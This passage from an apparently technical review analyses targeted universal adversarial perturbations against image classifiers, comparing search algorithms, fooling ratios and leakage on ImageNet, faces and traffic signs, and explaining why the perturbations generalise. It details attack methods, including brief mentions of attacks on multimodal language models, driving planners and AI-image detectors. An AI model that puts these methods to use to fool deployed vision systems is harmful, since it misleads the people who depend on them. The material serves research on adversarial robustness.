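Akhtar and colleagues run the search in two stages to save time. For the first 100 iterations, they ignore the other classes and fill both halves of the batch with source images, all with the target label. They then restart the algorithm from the resulting pattern, this time including images from other classes. The second stage runs for at least 100 iterations and until the fooling ratio reaches 80%.

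The batch size is 64 in the first stage and 128 in the second, but each iteration uses 64 source images in both stages. Over 200 iterations, the search draws 12,800 source images. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training photographs for most classes, so the search uses each photograph about ten times.

Images from other classes play a much smaller part. The search draws 6,400 of them in the first 100 iterations of the second stage, an average of between six and seven for each of the 999 other classes. It therefore tries to limit leakage using very few examples of any one class.

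If the running averages restart from zero in the second stage, as the printed algorithm specifies, the first step of that stage is another sign step, which moves every pixel value by a full grey level, except those already at the bound. The bias correction does not make this step smaller, because the normalisation cancels the correction.

As printed, the loop has no iteration limit, so it would run forever if no perturbation within the bound could reach the required fooling ratio. Akhtar and colleagues set a limit in some tests, allowing 450 iterations when they compared versions with and without the running averages, and 200 when they varied the norm bound.

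The 2019 preprint gives the time for 100 iterations with a batch size of 128 on an Nvidia Titan Xp, a graphics card with 12 GB of memory:

| Model | Minutes per 100 iterations |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.8 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.9 |
| Inception-V3 | 33.6 |

If an iteration with half as many images takes half as long, the shortest possible run takes about 28 minutes for VGG-16 and 50 minutes for Inception-V3. The attacker has to repeat the search for every new pair of source and target classes.

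This is slow for the amount of computation. On VGG-16 it takes about 0.09 seconds per image gradient, compared with about 0.02 seconds in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments on the same architecture. Different hardware could explain the gap. The loop also checks the fooling ratio before every iteration, which may add time because it runs the model on more images.

### Adding up steps for single images

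The older method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not average gradients at all. It adds up the smallest changes that relabel single images. Given the current perturbation v, the change r for an image x is the solution of

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + v + r) ≠ k(x)

The search for r uses DeepFool, an image-specific attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundaries near an image as flat surfaces and steps to the closest one. After each pass through the sample, the algorithm checks whether it has fooled enough images.

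Each update is computed for a single image, so it may undo earlier updates, especially for images that only just crossed a decision boundary. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. The result also depends on the order of the images. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample in different ways, they got different perturbations, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two.

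The attacker can make the method targeted by requiring that the label change to the target class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for MNIST and CIFAR10. For each image not yet classified as the target class, the algorithm finds the smallest ℓ∞ change that gives the image that label.

The search also projects the perturbation only once every k images. In a test with 3,000 CIFAR10 images and "frog" as the target class, projecting after every 100 images gave 97.61% of unseen images the target label. Projecting only once per pass was much faster but lowered this to 92.66%, probably because a perturbation that has grown far beyond the bound loses more when the projection shrinks it to fit.

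Solving an optimisation problem for every image takes a lot of computation. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced it with a fast gradient sign step towards the target class, which needs only one gradient per image. This makes the method similar to a stochastic gradient search with a batch size of one. However, it takes the sign of each image's gradient before any averaging, so a majority of images with weak gradients can outweigh a minority with strong ones.

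### Gradient steps with a capped loss

Shafahi and colleagues use a simpler stochastic gradient search than Akhtar and colleagues. At each step, they average the gradient of their capped loss over a batch, use it to update the perturbation, and project the result into the norm bound. By default, they use the sign of the batch gradient and a step size of 1. Their attack is untargeted and uses images from all classes, so it needs no second group of images to limit leakage.

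They compared this search with the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ten passes for each and an ℓ∞ bound of 10:

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, adding up single-image steps | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient steps on batches | 482 s | 953 s |
| Validation accuracy, single-image steps | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Validation accuracy, batch steps | 19.8% | 22.5% |

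The batch method was about 20 times faster on one network and 6 times faster on the other, and it did more damage on both. It is faster partly because it avoids DeepFool's inner loop and partly because it processes many images at once on a graphics card. The older method might have done as much damage with more passes, but it would have taken even longer.

Shafahi and colleagues also mention that stochastic gradient methods have convergence guarantees, but these require a decreasing step size, and the paper's main experiments use sign steps of a fixed size. The evidence for their method is therefore experimental, as it is for the search of Akhtar and colleagues.

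### Training a network to produce the perturbation

An attacker can also train a second network to produce the perturbation instead of adjusting it directly. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, feed 100 random numbers to a generator, which turns them into a pattern the size of an image. They scale the pattern, add it to a batch of images, clip the results and pass them to the classifier under attack. The input gradient is the same as in a direct search, but backpropagation continues into the generator's weights.

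The targeted loss is the margin loss from the previous section plus a penalty of 4 times the norm of the perturbation. The margin loss stops pushing an image toward the target class once that class has the highest score. The search starts with a perturbation at about a tenth of the permitted size and enlarges it whenever the loss stops falling.

Training a generator takes far more computation than searching for the perturbation directly. For ImageNet, the generator's last layer alone has about 154 million weights, while the pattern it produces has 150,528 values. Training makes 150 passes over 40,000 images, which requires six million image gradients, compared with at least 19,200 for Akhtar and colleagues.

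The trained generator can produce a new perturbation from each new set of random numbers. This variety does not seem to make the perturbations weaker. On CIFAR10, a generator trained with one fixed set of numbers caused an error rate of 66.1% on the VGG-19 network, and one trained with changing numbers caused 66.6%.

Other generators differ mainly in their input. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) starts from a fixed pattern and changes it to get different perturbations. UPSET, also from 2017, takes the target class as its input, so a single network can supply a perturbation for every class, as Akhtar and Mian explain in their survey.

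Akhtar and colleagues had to modify the generator of Hayes and Danezis before comparing it with their own search. They replaced the gradual enlargement with a projection at every step, which made the attack considerably stronger. Because the generator could not limit leakage, they stopped training it when its leakage reached that of their own method.

### Searches in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on very different systems still use the same basic loop, which draws random batches, averages the gradient and limits the perturbation's size. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* attacks Wi-Fi models and sets this limit relative to the dataset's average signal strength, because Wi-Fi signals have no equivalent of the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

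*Off the Rails* (2026) computes one perturbation for many driving scenes to mislead a system that plans a car's path. Much like the 2021 search, its search uses Adam and projects the perturbation into an ℓ∞ bound after every step, but it also lowers the learning rate during the run. The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the variance of the gradient is at most σ²/B for a batch of B scenes. Doubling the batch halves this limit but doubles the work per step, so an attacker with fixed computing time must choose between more accurate steps and more steps.

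Small batches can be a serious problem when the search involves several sources of randomness. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) covers attacks on models that process both images and text, where the attacker wants any source image to resemble a chosen target image. Existing attacks pick a random source image at each step and then take random local views of both the source and the target. The gradient depends so much on the chosen views that the search can turn into a random walk. The paper proposes averaging over several views of the target within each step. Akhtar and colleagues reduce noise by averaging over a batch and over past iterations, but their target is one fixed label, which adds no noise.

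The loss can also be much harder to compute than the cross-entropy of a label. *SteerTrace* (2026) looks for one perturbation that makes a model output a particular action from camera views and an instruction, again by minimising an average loss under an ℓ∞ bound. The model generates the action from noise over several denoising steps, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. Each image gradient therefore takes several passes through the action-generating part of the model, whereas a classifier needs only one pass.

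## Success on unseen images and spill-over to other classes

Akhtar and colleagues tested the search on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, which they drew at random. The perturbations had to turn airships into school buses, ostriches into zebras, lions into orangutans, bustards into camels, jellyfish into killer whales, lifeboats into white sharks, scoreboards into freight cars, pickelhaubes (spiked helmets) into stupas, space shuttles into steam locomotives, and rapeseed into butterflies. Each pair, network and norm bound had its own perturbation, 80 in all. The search used only training images, and the test used the 50 validation photographs of the source class. The averages over the ten pairs, in per cent, were:

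| Network | Fooling ratio, ℓ∞ = 15 | Leakage, ℓ∞ = 15 | Fooling ratio, ℓ2 = 4,500 | Leakage, ℓ2 = 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.6 | 29.9 | 87.4 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 31.1 | 89.8 | 38.0 |
| Inception-V3 | 71.0 | 24.1 | 70.8 | 45.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 86.4 | 37.1 | 90.2 | 56.0 |

On these older networks, a single pattern therefore gave roughly four in five new photographs one particular label out of a thousand.

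The stopping rule may explain why several averages are close to 80%. The search runs until it fools 80% of the source images, presumably training images, since it did not use the test images. On Inception-V3 the average on test images was nine points below that threshold, which suggests that the perturbations were less effective on new photographs. A higher threshold might have raised the ratios. A looser norm bound would also raise them, as Akhtar and colleagues note in their preprint, but it would make the perturbation easier to see.

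The two bounds in the table allow different kinds of perturbation. An ℓ2 length of 4,500 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each value by 4,500 / √150,528 ≈ 11.6. An ℓ∞ bound of 15 allows a greater ℓ2 length, up to 15 × 388 = 5,820. The ℓ2 bound allows larger changes to individual values, such as changing a tenth of them by about 37 each and leaving the rest alone. Because the two bounds have no common measure of size, the higher ℓ2 ratios on three of the networks don't show that the ℓ2 norm suits the attack better.

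Inception-V3 is the exception: its fooling ratio is almost the same under both bounds, and its leakage is nearly twice as high under ℓ2. Its standard input is 299 by 299 pixels, so a length of 4,500 comes to only 8.7 per value. If the experiment used that size, the ℓ2 bound was tighter for this network than for the other three.

### How much 50 photographs can show

If the true fooling ratio is p and there are n test images, the standard error of the measured ratio is √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 5.7 percentage points for p = 0.8 and n = 50. A measured ratio of 80% for one pair is therefore compatible with a true ratio from about 69% to 91%.

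The differences between pairs are often no larger than this. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the ratios for the ten pairs have standard deviations of 5.8 points on VGG-16 and 5.4 on ResNet-50, about what chance would produce if all the pairs were equally easy. The ratios on Inception-V3 run from 60% to 90%, and their standard deviation of 9.9 points is too large for chance to explain well, since chance would produce about 6.4.

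Some pairs seem harder than others. Bustard to camel had the lowest or second-lowest ratio on every network under the ℓ∞ bound, and airship to school bus was always among the top three. All four networks classified the same 50 bustards, though, so a few unusual photographs could have lowered every result, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. But *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also reports differences between pairs, for perturbations built to survive rotation and other changes to the image. Moving images from one dog class to another was easier than moving them from perfume to padlock.

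The averages are more reliable than the results for single pairs because each is based on 500 photographs and has a standard error of about two points, or three on Inception-V3. Sampling error could explain the one-point difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but not the 15-point difference between MobileNet-V2 and Inception-V3.

The precision of a fooling ratio depends on the number of test images. Akhtar and colleagues argue that their results deserve more confidence than earlier ones because they used far more data than the ImageNet validation set, but they used the extra data to search for perturbations. This may have improved the perturbations without making the fooling ratios more precise.

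### The comparison with a generator

Akhtar and colleagues used their modified version of the Hayes and Danezis generator as a baseline. Under the ℓ∞ bound, its average fooling ratio was 58.2% to 64.6%, depending on the network, which is 12 to 22 points below the direct search. Under the ℓ2 bound, it was 56.2% to 73.4%, which is 15 to 19 points below.

Stopping the generator's training at matched leakage gives a reasonable comparison if the attacker cares about leakage, but it favours the method that can control leakage. It also doesn't show what the generator could have achieved with more training.

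Without the modification, the generator reached only 10% to 15%. Hayes and Danezis had reported much higher success rates for their own targeted attacks, with a smaller ℓ∞ bound of 10 and images from all ImageNet classes:

| Target class | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 51.4% | 73.4% | 65.4% |
| Broccoli | 48.0% | 69.1% | 59.8% |
| Stone wall | 44.7% | 58.7% | 53.3% |

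A perturbation that gives half of all images the target label must also, on average, give that label to half the images in a class. The same method's success rate of only 10% to 15% on single classes, under a looser bound, is therefore hard to explain. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the low rate to their problem being harder than the one the generator was designed for. The smaller training set may also have contributed, since one source class has about 1,300 photographs and Hayes and Danezis had 40,000. The default settings may also have suited the new task poorly. Whatever the cause, the result reflects this adaptation of the method more than generators in general.

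### How selective the ImageNet perturbations are

Limiting leakage is meant to avoid suspicion, since a classifier that suddenly labels everything "school bus" is obviously under attack. Leakage of 30% is too high to avoid it. A typical VGG-16 perturbation, added to the whole ImageNet validation set, would send about 40 of the 50 source images to the target class, but also about 14,900 of the 49,900 images from the 998 remaining classes. Fewer than three in a thousand of the wrongly labelled images would come from the source class. An attacker who can add the pattern to source images alone has no need to limit leakage.

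The formal problem statement sets only a weak limit on spill-over. It requires the probability of the target label to be at least γ on the source class and below γ on all other images. With γ at 80%, a 79% probability on those other images would be acceptable. The algorithm doesn't enforce even this limit, because its stopping rule depends only on the source class.

Under the ℓ∞ bound, the fooling ratio exceeds the leakage by 47 to 51 points on all four networks. MobileNet-V2 has the highest fooling ratio and the highest leakage. This suggests that the perturbations differ across networks more in overall strength than in how well they single out the source class.

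In the supplement to their preprint, Akhtar and colleagues repeated the experiment without the images from other classes. Leakage rose by 18.5% on VGG-16, 21.9% on ResNet-50, 26.7% on MobileNet-V2 and 63.6% on Inception-V3. Fooling ratios changed by at most 5.2%, rising on Inception-V3 and falling on the other three models.

The leakage figures are probably relative increases, because adding 63.6 points to Inception-V3's 45.6% under the ℓ2 bound would give more than 100%. If so, the other classes lowered leakage under the ℓ∞ bound from about 35% to 30% on VGG-16 and from about 39% to 24% on Inception-V3. The reduction is useful on Inception-V3 and modest elsewhere.

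### Separate losses for chosen and spared classes

A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) got much lower leakage by using different loss functions for the two kinds of image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, started with an untargeted version, which spoils the model's accuracy on a chosen group of classes and spares the rest. If c is the label the model originally gives an image and zᵢ are the logits after the perturbation, the loss for an image from a chosen class is

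max( z_c − max over i ≠ c of zᵢ, 0 )

The loss for an image from the chosen classes is positive as long as the original label has the largest logit. It is zero once another class overtakes that label, and the image then no longer influences the search. Images from spared classes use cross-entropy with their original label. Lowering one logit seems to be easy, so the loss for the chosen classes would tend to outweigh the loss for the spared classes if it could keep falling below zero.

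As in the search of Akhtar and colleagues, half of each batch comes from the chosen classes and half from the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this mixture on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small images in 100 classes, with five chosen classes:

| Images in each batch | Accuracy lost on chosen classes | Accuracy lost on spared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen classes only | 63.20 points | 53.67 points |
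| Random mix of all classes | 8.00 points | 1.79 points |
| Half chosen, half spared | 48.80 points | 17.31 points |

A perturbation computed only on images from the chosen classes did nearly as much damage to the classes it was meant to spare. The attack hardly worked with a random mix of images, in which only one in twenty came from a chosen class.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ bound of 15, each attack covered a group of three classes, such as three kinds of shark. Depending on the group and the network, those classes lost between 20.0 and 78.7 points of accuracy, and the other classes lost between 12.9 and 20.4. The largest drop was for aircraft on ResNet-152, from 86.0% to 7.3%. The smallest was for space objects on VGG-16, where the perturbation was barely selective: the group lost 20.0 points and all the other classes lost 18.5.

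The same group then added a target class, which they call the sink class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a loss with three parts, L = L₁ + L₂ + αL₃. L₁ is the loss above, applied to a single source class. L₂ is a margin loss like that of Hayes and Danezis, with a floor that it reaches once the target class t leads all others by D:

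L₂ = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −D )

L₃ is the cross-entropy on images from other classes, and α sets its weight.

Benz and colleagues tested this on the same four networks as Akhtar and colleagues, again with ten random pairs and an ℓ∞ bound of 15. The average fooling ratio was around 75% and the average leakage 16%, compared with averages over the four networks of 79.4% and 30.6% for Akhtar and colleagues. However, Benz and colleagues used different pairs, such as wig to lab coat and photocopier to castle. The searches also differ in more than the loss. Benz and colleagues include images from spared classes in all 500 iterations, while Akhtar and colleagues add them only in the second stage, which may last just 100 iterations.

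When Benz and colleagues dropped L₃, the fooling ratio rose to almost 100%, but average leakage on ImageNet rose to 74.5%. Replacing L₁ and L₂ with cross-entropy terms gave an average fooling ratio of 83.5% and average leakage of 24.0% over four pairs on ResNet-50, which they judged worse than their own loss. They attribute this to cross-entropy acting on every logit and being unbounded. Akhtar and colleagues' search also uses cross-entropy for the source images, which could partly explain its higher leakage.

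The weight α gives the attacker direct control over the trade-off. On ResNet-50 it had these effects:

| Weight α | Fooling ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 cut leakage by more than half and reduced the fooling ratio by only four percentage points. The table probably describes a single pair, because all the fooling ratios are multiples of 2%, as 50 photographs of one class would give. Even so, it suggests that a high fooling ratio does not require leakage of 24% to 37%. The algorithm of Akhtar and colleagues has no such weight, because it always rescales the two groups of gradients to the same mean length.

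As Benz and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ bound, leakage rose steadily, while the fooling ratio climbed steeply between 2.5 and 10 and then levelled off at around 90%. Hayes and Danezis found a similar S-shaped curve for targeted attacks on CIFAR10. Some images were easy to fool because the model gave the true class and the target class almost equal probabilities. The images that changed label last were those where the true class was 1,000 to 10,000 times as probable as the target class.

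The attack is less selective when the source classes are more varied. Benz and colleagues used one perturbation to attack three unrelated classes, for example to get necklaces, four-poster beds and jerseys all classified as llamas. On VGG-16, the average fooling ratio was 69.5% and leakage was 27.8%.

### Faces and traffic signs

Leakage fell to under 2% when Akhtar and colleagues attacked a face recognition network. They picked five random pairs of people from VGG-Face2 and computed perturbations that make the network mistake the first person for the second, testing them on 50 photographs of each source person. Under the ℓ∞ bound of 15, the fooling ratios ranged from 74% to 88%, averaging 81.6%, and leakage was 1.9%. Under the ℓ2 bound of 4,500, the average fooling ratio was 78.8% and the average leakage 1.8%. The fooling ratios are about as high as on ImageNet, but the perturbations rarely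 made the network mistake anyone other than the source person for the target.

In the 2019 preprint, Akhtar and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a face takes up most of the image. The photographs were cropped to the face, so the search has little background to use and must rely on features of the person. An ostrich photograph, by contrast, may be largely grass and sky, which also appear in photographs of many other animals. The 2021 article repeats the results but leaves out this explanation.

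Benz and colleagues found equally low leakage on a dataset of German traffic signs. In their best case, the perturbation fooled the network on every test image of one sign, with leakage of 1.1% on VGG-16 and 1.6% on ResNet-20. They suspect that the attack is easy to confine because photographs of the same sign differ little. This explanation fits the traffic signs, but faces in VGG-Face2 vary a lot in expression and lighting.

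Their own results on a collection of household objects for training robots raise another difficulty. Fooling ratios were above 94%, but leakage was around 30%, even though many of the classes are a single object, such as one particular cup, and their images should be quite uniform too. Neither group tested its explanation. One could test the conjecture about faces by cropping ImageNet photographs to their main object and checking whether leakage falls.

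### Newer classifiers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The most relevant results on these models come from attacks that share only some features with Akhtar and colleagues' search, so the results don't give a directly comparable fooling ratio.

The untargeted universal perturbation that worked so well on unseen pathology images was aimed at a vision transformer. As a control, Wang and colleagues added unstructured random noise to the images, and it had a negligible effect on all the models they tested. The damage therefore came from the perturbation's pattern and not from a general sensitivity to noise.

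*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) covers universal, targeted perturbations that an attacker computes without access to the model under attack. On CIFAR-100, across five target classes, they succeeded on 90.2% to 97.9% of images for ViT, a vision transformer, and on 87.1% to 96.3% for Swin, a related design. An attacker with full access could do at least as well under the same norm bound, because they could use the same perturbations. On this evidence, transformers are not inherently resistant to targeted universal perturbations.

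The convolutional networks in the same test were harder to fool with some targets. With "road" as the target class, the success rate was 14.6% on a ResNet and 93.1% on ViT. *One Surrogate* attributes such weak results to classes that depend on features, such as colour, that a perturbation can't easily imitate. That would not explain the high success rate on ViT for the same target.

Image-specific attacks with full access to the model also succeed against transformers. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), such an attack fooled ViT-B almost 100% of the time. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that ViT needed a larger ℓ∞ bound (about 13 on the 0–255 scale) than convolutional networks for comparable success. The paper illustrates its targeted attacks with only three images, so this is weak evidence that ViT is more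 robust.

*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) attacks a detector of AI-generated images with a perturbation restricted to a band along the top or bottom of the picture. One shared perturbation made the detector classify about 35% of fake images as real, fewer than perturbations tailored to each image did. The detector has only two labels, so any misclassified fake image is labeled real, and a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one.

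## Why the perturbation works on images it was not computed on

The search of Akhtar and colleagues sets 150,528 pixel values using about 1,300 photographs of the source class. With so many free values and so few photographs, one might expect a perturbation that fits those photographs and fails on all others. But on most of the networks it also gave about four in five new photographs the target label. The natural explanation has five premises:

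1. For a small perturbation, an image's gain in log-probability for the target is the dot product of the perturbation with that image's own ascent direction, the input gradient of the target's log-probability.
2. The ascent directions of different images have a component in common.
3. Averaging over images keeps the common component, while the rest mostly cancels.
4. The images in the sample represent the distribution.
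5. The same picture holds for perturbations as large as the norm bound.

The first premise is the linear approximation behind Lemma 4.1, which holds for any smooth model if the perturbation is small enough. The other premises are claims about particular networks and images, and any of them could be false.

### A model with one shared direction

Suppose that image i has the ascent direction

gᵢ = s + 3eᵢ

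where s is a vector of length 1 that all images share, and eᵢ is a vector of length 1 that belongs to image i alone. All of these vectors are at right angles to one another. Each ascent direction has a length of √10 ≈ 3.16, and only a tenth of its squared length lies on the shared axis. The perturbation has length 1.

A perturbation tailored to image i points along gᵢ and gains 3.16 on that image. On another image it gains 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, because the two images' ascent directions overlap only along the shared axis.

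The average direction over n images is s + (3/n)(e₁ + … + eₙ). The shared part keeps its length of 1, while the private part shrinks to 3/√n. A perturbation along this average gains √(1 + 9/n) on each image in the sample and 1/√(1 + 9/n) on a new image:

| Images in the sample | Gain on those images | Gain on a new image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 900 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

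Without the shared component, a perturbation computed on 9 images still gains 1.0 on each of them, but it gains nothing on a new image. Success on a small sample is therefore poor evidence of a shared direction.

The shared component can be weak. In this model, any two ascent directions have a cosine of only 0.1, yet 900 images are enough to find the shared axis almost exactly. However, a shared perturbation has to be 3.16 times as long as one tailored to a single image to produce the same gain.

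The number of pixels doesn't appear in these formulas, and this is true beyond the model. Let ḡ be the average ascent direction over the sample and μ the average over the whole distribution. A perturbation p gains p · ḡ on the sample and p · μ on new images, on average, so the shortfall on new images is p · (ḡ − μ). If p has length η at most, the expected shortfall is at most

η σ / √n

where σ² is the mean squared distance of individual ascent directions from μ. The limit on the perturbation's length prevents it from overfitting much, however many pixels it has. For 900 images in the model, this gives a shortfall of at most 0.1, and the actual one is 0.01. The guarantee covers only the linear part of the gain, though, so it does not settle the fifth premise.

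### Where a shared direction could come from

In a linear classifier, different images share much of their ascent direction towards a target class. If the logit of class k is wₖ · x, the ascent direction for target t is w_t − Σₖ pₖwₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. For an image that the model confidently labels y, this is nearly w_t − w_y, so all confidently classified ostriches have nearly the same ascent direction towards "zebra". Images from two different classes still share the term w_t, and their ascent directions have a cosine of 0.5 if the weight vectors are equally long and at right angles. This shared term may also be why leakage is so hard to avoid, because adding evidence for a zebra raises the zebra logit on photographs of every class.

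An untargeted attack has no such common term. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear classifier with two equally common classes. Images of the two classes must move in opposite directions, so a single perturbation can fool the classifier on only half of the images.

A deep network has a different gradient at every image, but training may still create a shared direction. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks sort inputs with d coordinates and length √d into a positive and a negative class. If the training examples are nearly at right angles and there are not too many of them, gradient training with very small steps that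 reaches zero loss leads to a network with a weakness along a single vector:

z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Here yᵢ, the label of example xᵢ, is +1 or −1. Subtracting z moves every positive training example into the negative class, and adding z moves every negative example into the positive class. So −z is a targeted universal perturbation for the positive examples.

The proof works because the trained network's weights are weighted sums of training examples. Subtracting z lowers the input to every unit that increases the positive class's score and raises the input to every unit that decreases it. Each unit changes a little, and the effects add up because they all lower that score.

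The simplest example has d training inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate, and compares two networks that classify all of them correctly. The first has a threshold on each unit, so that only one unit is active per input, and changing a label takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2. The second has smaller weights and no thresholds, which is the kind of solution that training favours, and a single vector of length 2.83 flips every positive example. With 10,000 coordinates, the inputs have length 100 and the first network's labels change only with a perturbation of length 50 or more, while 2.83 is still enough for the second. The inputs are all at right angles to each other and have nothing in common, so the direction that flips all the positive examples comes entirely from the network.

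The theorem covers only the training examples of two-layer networks with two classes. It also caps the number of examples and excludes tight clusters among those that determine the margin. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 coordinates, Vardi and colleagues used far more examples than the cap allows, and one small vector still flipped the predicted class of every example on the margin. These examples made up at least 92% of the total. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the data were random points with random labels, which are very unlike photographs.

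*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) has a related theorem for two-layer ReLU networks, which includes the result of Vardi and colleagues as a special case. The perturbation again depends on the input only through its sign, and the same perturbation works on every network that training might converge to.

### Evidence from decision boundaries

For deep networks, the best evidence on the second premise comes from measurements of decision boundaries. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near that image. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these directions for many validation images on CaffeNet and collected them in a matrix. Its singular values give the combined strength of the directions along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The singular values fell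 off much faster than for random directions, so a few axes account for most of the orientations.

They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 strongest axes and added it to images they had not used to find the axes. This changed the labels of nearly 38% of those images. A random vector from the whole pixel space changed 10%, and their universal perturbation changed 85%.

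A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the 100 axes. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions has a component of about 200 along any given direction, and a typical image is about 50 from its nearest boundary. If the boundaries were flat and their normals lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, the vector would carry about 40% of images across. The close match is partly luck, because images differ in their distance from the boundary and can also cross other boundaries. But a random vector couldn't fool more than half of the images in this way, because it points away from the boundary as often as towards it. To reach 85%, a perturbation must either point towards the boundary for most images or work with either sign.

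The 2017 paper turns the flat-boundary idea into a theorem. Measure lengths in units of an image's distance from its boundary, and suppose that the boundary orientations lie in a space of m dimensions. Then a vector of length at most

√(e m) / δ

changes the label of all but a share δ of the images, if the attacker may choose for each image whether to add or subtract it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that m is usually larger than the number of classes in deep networks. With 1,000 dimensions and δ = 0.2, the theorem allows a vector 260 times as long as a tailored perturbation, or about 13,000 for a typical ImageNet image. Their actual perturbations had a length of 2,000 and one fixed sign. They concluded that flat boundaries explain only part of the weakness.

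Their second explanation is that boundaries curve around the images. For example, an image might be inside a circle of radius 50, at a distance of 1 from the nearest point on the circle. If the image moves at right angles to the shortest way out, it crosses the circle after a distance of √(2 × 50 − 1), or about 10. It would never cross a flat boundary by moving in that direction. It crosses the circle whether it moves left or right, so the sign of the perturbation no longer matters.

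If the boundaries around most images curve in this way along the same m dimensions, with curvature κ of at least one over the circle's radius, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation of length

√(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

that fools all but a share δ of the images, plus an allowance for directions in which the curvature condition fails. For a radius of 50, 100 dimensions and δ = 0.1, the length is about 19. The flat-boundary theorem gives 165 for 100 dimensions and the same δ. The radius is only an illustration, not a measured value.

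To test the theory, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and found the directions of strongest average curvature around 100 CIFAR10 training images. Random vectors from the space of these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. Their 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do as well. Vectors from the space of boundary orientations changed fewer labels, which is good evidence that curvature matters, at least on this network.

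Curvature also affects the gradient search. Once the search has built up a perturbation p, the ascent direction at the perturbed image is approximately g + Hp, where g is the original ascent direction and H is the matrix of second derivatives at the image. If different images have similar curvature, their Hp terms point in similar directions, even if their g terms have little in common. The search of Akhtar and colleagues recomputes the gradient at every iteration, so it can pick up this shared component as the perturbation grows. On this account, the fifth premise is partly wrong in a way that helps the attacker.

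The curvature theory faces two objections. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, so strictly speaking its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. The theory therefore has to refer to how the boundary bends over larger distances. It also assumes that images share their curved directions. The LeNet experiment supports this assumption, but neither the theory nor the experiment explains why it would hold.

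### Images as noise

In 2020, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the KAIST group that worked on limiting leakage, proposed an explanation that does not depend on boundaries. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, they argue that a targeted universal perturbation carries strong evidence for the target class, while the photographs act as noise, which is usually seen as the perturbation's role.

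They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, then computed how strongly the list of 1,000 logits for the sum correlated with the list for each of the other two inputs. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

To check that this correlation is meaningful, they first added the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs. The network gave 445 of the sums the same label as one of their two photographs. In 96% of these cases, the sum's logits correlated more strongly with that photograph's logits than with the other's.

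When a universal perturbation with the target class "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits of the perturbed image correlated more strongly with those of the perturbation alone than with those of the original photograph. The correlation with the original was close to zero. With random noise instead, even at a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels, the logits of the noisy photograph had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original. A perturbation tailored to the photograph behaved more like noise. Its own logits were only weakly related to those of the perturbed image, so it seems to work only in combination with its photograph.

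This account makes generalisation unsurprising. If the perturbation supplies the evidence for the target class by itself, it should work on nearly any photograph. The attacker should also be able to compute it from nearly any photographs, and Zhang and colleagues tested this. They replaced the ImageNet training images with photographs from COCO and VOC, two collections for object detection, or from Places365, a collection of scenes. With an ℓ∞ bound of 10 and images from all ImageNet classes as the test, the average targeted fooling ratios over eight target classes were, in per cent:

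| Images used in the search | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 | 59.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| COCO | 47.2 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 |
| VOC | 46.9 | 58.9 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
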